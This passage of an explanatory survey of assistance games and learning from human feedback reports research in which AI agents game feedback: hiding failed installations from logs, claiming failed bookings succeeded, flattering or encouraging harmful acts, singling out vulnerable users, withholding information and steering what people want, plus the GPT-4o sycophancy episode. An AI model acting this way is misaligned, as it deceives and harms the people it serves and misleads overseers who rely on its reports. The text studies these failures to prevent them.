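A person can also inform the agent unintentionally while finding out what they like. Chan and colleagues model this as a game with several options. In each round, the person suggests an option, the agent decides which one to use, and the person finds out how good it was. The agent sees the suggestions but not how good the options were.

The agent can help successfully as long as the person suggests whichever option has the best average result so far more often than they suggest any other. The agent can then try every option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise use the one the person has suggested most. The occasional trials keep the pair from missing a better desk layout, and using the most frequent suggestion filters out the person's mistakes. The pair eventually chooses the best option almost every time.

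The agent cannot do better than the person's suggestions allow, however clever it is. With $N$ options, an agent that chooses wrongly with probability at most $f$ needs suggestions that carry at least

$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For four options and a 10% chance of error, this is 0.8 bits.

As a result, a person who learns badly on their own can be easy to help. Suppose someone repeats an option after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. On their own, they never settle on one option, because even the best one sometimes fails. But an agent can infer from each of their suggestions whether the last attempt succeeded. It can then keep a record of the results and choose as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

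Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four options and 50 rounds, where each attempt either succeeded or failed. With help, the person who switched after failures had an average of 3.5 fewer successes than if they had always used the best option. The best learner without help had 3.2 fewer. The table shows how much help changed the number of successes for people who learned in different ways:

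| How the person learns | Agent knows how they learn | Agent thinks they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats successes, switches after failures | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to the chance that they are best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper-credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
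| Learns almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help than alone, and worse than the person who simply switched after failures. An ideal agent would avoid this loss by following the near-optimal learner's suggestions, so Chan and colleagues attribute it to imperfect training. Across the strategies they compared, people whose early suggestions revealed more about the best option did better with help.

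The right-hand column shows how badly an agent does when it assumes that the person already knows what they like. In four of the five cases, the person would have done better without help. An agent trained for the learner in the top row helped all four weaker learners, so an agent may not need to know exactly how a person learns. Chan and colleagues haven't tested any of this with real people.

In a version where the agent could either choose an option itself or let the person choose, it learned to work in three stages. It first tried all the options so the person could judge them, then watched what the person chose, and finally took over and chose the option that seemed best. An agent that assumed the person already knew what they liked skipped the trials. For the desk, this suggests setting up a different layout each day for a week before paying attention to which one the person prefers.

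### People who train their recommender

People who use recommendation systems often try to influence what the system learns. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who enjoys a guilty-pleasure song but ignores it so that they won't be recommended too many others like it.

Researchers built a music player and tested it with 750 people. Half were told to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half were told only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical tastes. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The player did not adapt its songs to what people did, so the algorithm could not have caused any differences in their behaviour.

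People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed people's behaviour on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues concluded from the pattern of results that these changes were not mainly due to participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

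Cen and colleagues distinguish a *naive* person, who does whatever is best at the moment, from a *strategic* one, who also considers what the algorithm will recommend next. Suppose clicking on a cat video is worth +1 to people who like cats and −1 to people who don't, and skipping it is worth 0. A strategic cat lover expects a click to fill their next ten recommendations with cats, worth 2 in total because they will soon get bored. They expect skipping to lead to a better mix, worth 5. Overall, skipping is therefore worth 5 to them and clicking only 3. People who dislike cats almost always skip.

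| The person skips the video | Belief that they like cats |
|---|---|
| Before the skip | 0.50 |
| After the skip, if the agent assumes a naive person | 0.27 |
| After the skip, if the agent allows for strategy | 0.47 |

If the person is strategic, the skip is almost no evidence of whether they like cats. An agent that overlooks this will wrongly conclude that a cat lover who skips probably dislikes cats. To avoid this mistake, the agent needs to know what the person believes about the algorithm, and that belief may be wrong.

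Clicks collected under one algorithm may also poorly predict what people would do under another. If a music service starts learning from listening time, people may press "like" less often even if they enjoy the music just as much. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) develops the theory behind the experiment and argues that it applies to any platform that learns from its users. The experiment shows that people adapt this way, but it doesn't measure how much worse the resulting recommendations are.

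Most of these people are trying to teach the system what to recommend, not to deceive it, and they use the few signals available to them. A button labeled "I like this, but don't show me more" would let the cat lover be honest about liking something without being shown more of it.

### Robots that steer people into revealing their goals

An agent can also choose actions that make the person reveal their goal. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) looks for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if someone might be making salad or stew, the robot can help gather the ingredients both dishes need, then watch whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

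The robot has a list of possible goals and the usual ways of achieving each. Before it acts, it simulates several of its own moves and the person's likely responses. It scores each simulation by whether the robot's moves would be useful for many goals and how much the person's responses would reveal about their goal. In a cooking task, as the robot finishes the jobs that suit every recipe, the person is left with the ones that show what they are making.

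Ghose and colleagues tested this with a simulated cook and 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps:

| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.70 |
| Gaining as much information as possible | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Following its current best guess (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 |

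The robot that tried to gain as much information as possible often did something specific too early. In one trial with a real robot, it fetched an onion when the cook was making a smoothie, and the pair needed seven extra steps. With the robot that steered towards decision points, they needed one extra step. There were only two trials with a real robot, and one of the researchers played the cook.

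In the kitchen, this steering usually causes the person little trouble, because they want the robot to know what they are making. It is less welcome if they haven't decided yet. Someone who wanted to chop vegetables while choosing between salad and stew may find that the robot has left them only jobs that commit them to one or the other. The tests couldn't reveal this problem because the cook in them always had a fixed goal and could not wait.

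Ghose and colleagues used the same approach in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person wants to keep their plan secret. The robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point. It then slips out of sight and watches where the hider goes when they think nobody is looking. In trials with real robots, where a researcher controlled the hider, the seeker took an average of 27 time steps to catch it. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only chased the hider took 24 longer.

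That is fair in a game the hider has agreed to play, but a home robot could use the same method to startle someone and see which drawer they run to protect. The method's scoring rule counts progress on the task and information about the person, but not whether the person wants the robot to know. A question at least gives them the chance to refuse. Probing becomes intrusive when it takes that chance away, or when the robot doesn't need the answer to help. Designers could therefore limit a robot to probes that would still work if it explained them openly. This would allow helping with the shared ingredients but rule out hiding to watch someone.

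A person who recognizes the probe can also mislead the agent, as the cat lover does by skipping a video. The hider in these experiments always made the same evasive move and then returned to its original route, so the results don't show how well the seeker would do against someone who had worked out what it was doing.

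## What goes wrong when the agent can shape the feedback it learns from?

An agent can adapt to how people give ratings, just as people adapt to a recommendation algorithm when they skip a cat video to improve their recommendations. If an agent that makes soup is rewarded for a person's approval, it gains as much from convincing them that the soup is good as from making good soup, and convincing them is sometimes easier.

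*Feedback gaming* means getting good feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of helping them. An agent can learn to do this without planning any deception. If it happens not to mention a mistake and the person gives a thumbs-up, training makes it a little more likely to leave the next one out of its report.

### Hiding a failed installation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while the person sees only a log. The agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 to the person and CUDA is worth 10, while a failed attempt lowers the total by 5. The agent can also switch off error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure lowers the total by 1 more.

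Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure, and considers the two equally likely:

| What happened | True value | Value in the person's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

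The −2 is the average of 1, for stopping after the driver, and −5, for a hidden failure. An agent that logs its errors is worth 3.5 on average, and the person also estimates 3.5. An agent that hides them is worth 3.0, but the person estimates 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

A more suspicious person gives hiding a lower rating. If they think a silent log means a hidden failure with probability $q$, they rate that log at $1 - 6q$. They rate an honest failure at −4, so honesty gets the higher rating only when $q$ is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

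### Too little evidence or too much

A person's suspicion can also lead the agent to make a worse choice. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and the person is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But this person would value stopping at −4.4, while they would correctly value trying to install CUDA with full logging at −2.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

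Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing what a policy $\pi$ is worth, $J(\pi)$, with what it looks worth to the person, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the result and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Compared with the policy that is truly best for the person:

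- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and the person overestimates it more.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it is worth less and the person underestimates it less.

Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and attempting the hopeless installation is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

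They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of these failures whenever the top-rated policy isn't truly best and the truly best policy isn't top-rated. The top-rated policy looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, so the person must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons from a Boltzmann-rational person.

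An obvious fix is to give the learning program a correct account of what the person can see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated people in four small cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The fix led to the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the person's ratings can't show how much they value success with messages on and how much they value it with messages off.

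### Training language models on thumbs-up ratings

These examples prove that the incentive exists, but not that a language model would discover it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated people, who rated its replies. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the process repeated. Other language models played the people in four settings:

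| Setting | The simulated person | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, discourage the trip or act as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks |
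| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question and likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned this behaviour.

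The booking setting closely resembles the hidden installation error. Admitting that the booking had failed tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned not to admit it. It sometimes did so without lying directly. After a failed attempt, for example, it might ask whether the person really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style test with a mixed population. Some people had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest had backgrounds suggesting independence and gave more sensible ratings.

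Even when only 2% of people were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those people while treating everyone else appropriately. A group this small is enough if the model can tell who is in it. Suppose that out of every 100 people, two reward harmful encouragement and 98 punish it. A model that has to treat everyone alike does best by giving good advice, but one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100 by giving harmful encouragement only to the two.

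The effect persisted when the descriptions did not label people as gullible, which suggests that the model could use other clues in their backgrounds. The model learned whom it could exploit through personalisation, the same process that normally adapts it to what each person likes.

This also makes the harm hard to detect, because a test that doesn't include vulnerable people can't show how the model treats them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of people were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

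### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

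They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

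In some settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that got through. A filter can block particular ways of pleasing the person, but if training keeps rewarding whatever pleases them, the reward still favours any way that the filter misses.

Williams and colleagues also gave one trained model a private space to write its reasoning before replying. They had never trained the model on written reasoning, yet it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the person. They compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. Written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that checking a model's reasoning for openly bad motives would miss much of the problem.

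### How far simulated people can be trusted

The people in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because anyone who chose the harmful action automatically had a good experience. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since only a small minority of real people would need to react this way.

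That is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible. But it doesn't show that real vulnerable people would give such consistent ratings, or that a model could recognise those people as easily from ordinary conversations. The experiments show what happens when training includes exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real people give.

According to Williams and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that RLHF can lead a model to convince real evaluators that its wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. These evaluators were judging answers, not asking for help with their own lives. A model usually knows nothing about its evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Williams and colleagues therefore expect feedback gaming to be easier when the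 ratings come from the people the model is helping. This is plausible, but persuading an evaluator that faulty code works is very different from encouraging someone to take drugs.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

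The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the problem they caused.

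The update also passed OpenAI's checks before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users and released it partly because they seemed to like it. The measures in that trial included thumbs-up ratings, which can't expose a model that has become too good at winning approval.

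In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to people's long-term satisfaction. Someone who sends an angry message on a chatbot's advice may be grateful that evening and regret it a week later, so a rating collected on the first day would miss the regret.

### Conversations that people rate highly

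Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. To protect people's privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could *disempower* someone:

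- It could give the person false beliefs, for example by confirming that their neighbours are spying on them.
- It could replace the person's own judgement of what is right, for example by declaring that their partner is toxic.
- It could lead the person to act against their own values, for example by writing every message they send to someone they are dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

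In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic-style training would use to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so it did not reliably discourage such replies.

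These results don't show that thumbs-up ratings caused the behaviour, because people who want reassurance may be more likely both to have such conversations and to rate them well. The researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment, because they rarely knew what a person truly valued or did afterwards. They also point out that people may sincerely want to defer to an assistant.

Among the people who described what happened next, several who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it and felt the words were not their own. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to lower their rating. Collecting ratings later would therefore capture regret, but would help much less when people never discover that the agent misled them.

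Sharma and colleagues found that false beliefs usually developed when Claude agreed too readily with what people already suspected, and that it rarely invented facts. People often asked for reassurance, received it and built on it. The simulated political conversations followed a similar pattern, but the study of Claude doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people to improve its ratings.

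### Would sharing the person's goal remove the problem?

Laidlaw and colleagues argued that the shared reward in an assistance game removes the agent's incentive to deceive. An agent that knows the person can't see a failed installation should not treat their thumbs-up as approval of the failure, so it gains nothing by hiding the error.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows this with another CUDA installation, which succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person is better off not running it and getting 0. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation and get 0.5 on average. An agent that shares their goal will therefore turn on the log,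 even though this reveals its failures.

They also found that such an agent may still withhold information. An action is *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but left the person better informed. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why an agent with exactly the person's goals might take such an action.

**The agent can't communicate what it knows.** Suppose a person is choosing between ten versions of CUDA, and only the agent knows which two are compatible with the rest of the software. If the agent can't send a message, it can remove the other eight from the list. A person choosing at random would then be certain to pick a working version, up from a 20% chance.

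Even if the person chooses as well as anyone could, the agent still has to shorten the list. It doesn't need to if it can tell the person which versions work, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. If the person knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when we count what the person can infer from the agent's whole policy, at least one optimal pair of policies for the agent and the person always avoids interference.

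**An agent can mislead a person to learn what they prefer.** Suppose a person is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand. The person cares much less about the brand than about whether a computer is built for graphics chips, but this choice can't reveal that preference. The agent can make one of the computers look as if it is built for graphics chips, see which one the person picks, and use what it learns in later decisions.

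A person playing optimally could make this trick unnecessary by using their choice as a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines". But people are unlikely to agree on such a code with their assistant, so letting them state their preference is more realistic. Letting the agent send messages to the person isn't enough, because only the person has the missing information.

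**The person makes mistakes.** Suppose the person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which setting is right and how much it is worth. A short page shows only which is right, so the person expects it to be worth 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$:

| What the agent shows | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
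|---|---|---|
| Full page, right setting worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Full page, right setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, average of both cases | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short page | 98% | 3.93 |

The short page is better because the person chooses more carefully when they think more is at stake. A person who always chose the better setting would get 4 from either page, so this reason disappears under optimal play. Letting the person and the agent share private information doesn't remove it, because the problem can arise when neither has any.

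This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, in which people sometimes choose the worse option even when they know which is better. Emmons and colleagues give the intuition that people are more likely to misread a long page. Long manuals do confuse people, but the formula doesn't account for length.

| Reason for withholding information | Does optimal play by the person remove it? | Does communication remove it? |
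|---|---|---|
| To pass on what the agent knows | No | Yes, if the agent can tell the person |
| To learn what the person prefers | Yes, but it may need an implausible code | Yes, if the person can tell the agent |
| To prevent mistakes | Yes | No |

The theorems about communication assume that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so an agent with a chat window could still have some reason to withhold information.

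### When the agent underestimates the person

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to see how much an agent should hide. Each product's worth is the sum of two qualities, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first quality of each product. The agent sees the second quality of two products and can hide products before the person chooses.

If the person chooses almost at random, the agent should hide four of the five products and so make the choice itself. Under the rules of the game, this raises the average value from 1.00 to 1.21. For a person who always picks the product with the best visible quality, the same policy lowers the average from 1.33 to 1.21, because the choice no longer uses what the person knows.

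An agent that assumes too low a $\beta$ would therefore take choices away from someone who can make them well. When the agent could ask about tea or soup, the same mistake led only to an unnecessary question. Here the person may never find out that they had other options, so they can't correct the agent.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that agents could show when they are withholding information and let the person override them. A shortened list could include a button that shows every version, and a short page could link to the full manual. Instead of using the trick with the two computers, the agent could ask which kind the person prefers. An agent that shares the person's goals would lose very little by being open in these cases, whereas the agent that hid its failed installation would lose the higher rating that made hiding worthwhile.

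## What goes wrong when the agent can change what the person wants?

An agent that hides a burnt pan changes what the person says about dinner, but they still want a dinner that isn't burnt. An agent that makes soup every evening until the person stops wanting tea has changed what they want. One way to distinguish these cases is to imagine showing the person everything the agent did. Someone who saw the burnt pan would take back their praise, but someone who had come to love soup would still love it. Full logs and better-informed ratings can therefore prevent feedback gaming without preventing agents from changing what people want.

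The assistance game doesn't cover changes in what the person wants either, because it defines the goal as fixed from the start. People change one another's tastes all the time, and a good cook may help someone by widening theirs. But when some wishes are easier to satisfy than others, an agent scored on satisfaction has a reason to encourage the easy ones.

### When the goal can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard planning model to include such changes. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) has states and agent actions, as the assistance game does, and three parts that allow for change:

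- $\Theta$, the conditions the person can be in. Each condition $\theta$ fixes how they rate things.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the person to $\theta'$ after the agent does $a$.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, how a person in condition $\theta$ rates that step.

In the assistance game, the agent's actions changed only the state, but here they can also change $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function and how its actions affect the person. The agent therefore has nothing left to infer, and the only open question is which of the person's wishes should count.

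A condition $\theta$ includes beliefs and moods as well as lasting preferences, because existing methods for learning rewards can't separate them. For example, a person may rate soup lower after eating than when hungry. The model represents this as a change in $\theta$, just as it would a new false belief or a real change of values.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. His ratings depend on who he is at the time:

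| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both sets of ratings. Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone throughout is worth 100 to his old self and −1,000 to the conspiracy theorist. Showing him the material every time is worth −1,000 and 1,000. To score a policy, the designer has to choose which $\theta$ goes in the place of the question mark:

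$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_?}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps that the agent plans for.

A natural choice is to let each moment be rated by the person living through it. The first exposure then costs 100, because Bob as he was hates it, but every later one earns 100:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
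| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The agent's best strategy is to convert Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have roughly the same objective, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

Defending the conversion on the grounds that Bob ends up much happier requires assuming that ratings from different times can be added up, and that a 100 from the converted Bob means as much as a 100 from the old Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The second would fail if a fanatic simply gives more extreme ratings.

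### Holding people to their first wishes

The designer could use Bob's initial ratings throughout, so that the agent gains nothing by changing them. The agent then leaves Bob alone if he starts as his old self, but keeps feeding him conspiracy theories if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he later loses interest in them, it draws him back in, against what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning a reward model once and then training an agent on it can have the same effect. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what a man wanted in his first week would keep encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking that he might otherwise have questioned. Retraining it later may not help, because he may report the same wish again.

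An agent that ignores changes in the person's wishes can still cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An agent that counts only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step as a poet at −10.

An assistant can also hold people back while constantly updating its record of them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people with personal assistants in a society whose conditions keep changing. At each step, the person's values move a fraction $w$ of the way towards those that suit current conditions, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the assistant's record of them. The record moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way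 towards the person. If we leave out the influence of other people and random changes, and let conditions drift at a steady pace, their equations put the person behind by

$$\text{lag in steps} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With their standard value of $w = 0.05$:

| Assistant's pull, $\alpha$ | Speed of updating, $\lambda$ | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 steps |
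| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps |

The record stays $1/\lambda$ steps behind the person no matter how strong the pull is. Someone who checks whether the assistant still understands them will therefore see no change, even as they and the assistant fall further behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Their model assumes that some set of values suits the times best and that the assistant can only pull people backwards, so a weaker pull was bound to come out better. But changing slowly can also be a virtue if society is changing for the worse, and they acknowledge that resistance is sometimes a moral duty. The useful result is the ratio $\alpha/\lambda$, which shows that an influential assistant needs to update its record quickly, though nobody has measured either number for a real assistant.

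### Planning less far ahead

Designers could protect Bob by having the agent plan only two steps ahead, but Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon has mixed effects. A short horizon rules out kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives the agent less time to make up the reward it loses by attempting other kinds. But it also keeps the agent from taking into account any harm that appears after the horizon.

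A long horizon is dangerous because it can reward an agent for changing what the person wants. Suppose a contented tea drinker rates each evening at 5 and a contented soup drinker at 6. Converting the tea drinker takes ten evenings of unwanted soup, each rated 0. This loses 50 points, and each later evening gains 1, so conversion gives a higher total over any horizon longer than 60 evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

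Planning too short a distance ahead causes problems too. Clickbait gets a higher rating today but leaves people disillusioned with their recommendations, so later ratings fall. An agent that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait, while one that looks further avoids it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. An agent with a very short horizon is also less useful, because it can't learn to teach a subject that takes several lessons.

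### Eight ways to decide whose wishes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which wishes an agent should serve:

| Notion of alignment | Wishes that count | What it recommends for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Convert him if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
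| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Convert him, even with a horizon of one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one | Locks in bad starting points and pushes the poet into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the agent | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
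| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he is one already | Chooses clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on which Bob the designer picks | Somebody has to pick, and the poet may still end up in poetry |
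| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leave him alone | May leave the agent nothing it is allowed to do |

They consider ordinary RLHF for language models close to final reward, because raters judge a reply after it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy $\pi$ passes if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

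$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta$$

Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that a person in condition $\theta$ would give policy $\pi$ on average, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The agent may give a cooking lesson that both the tea drinker and the future soup lover would welcome, even though it changes the person.

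### Does every notion fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions they tested either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They applied each notion to five small examples and labelled the results desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Six of the notions produced a clearly undesirable result at least once, which is enough to show that those six can't be trusted in every situation.

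The case against constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD is weaker. Neither did anything labelled undesirable, so the complaint is that both recommend doing nothing too often. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the example. Doing nothing is right for Bob. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad she did and wants to do more. Both rules recommend leaving her alone, which respects her wishes at the time but makes the trainer useless.

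ParetoUD does sometimes recommend changing what a person wants. In a third example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. The rule recommends making him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims higher and drinks the amount he originally wanted. Every version of him rates this at least as highly as being left alone, yet many people would hesitate to approve it.

Diana's example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so no formula that uses only these numbers, even one not yet proposed, can have the trainer nudge Diana and the recommender leave Bob alone. But this argument works only because the model omits what makes the two cases feel different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but reply that designers will rarely manage to include everything that matters. Their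 examples therefore show that ratings alone can't determine which influence is acceptable, but not that an acceptable assistant is impossible. Carroll and colleagues themselves observe that people help one another without a theory of changing selves.

Another weakness of the cautious rules is that they need a policy that counts as doing nothing, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait instead, ParetoUD would have kept it, because readers who still trust the feed rate clickbait higher.

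### Learning that the agent can't steer

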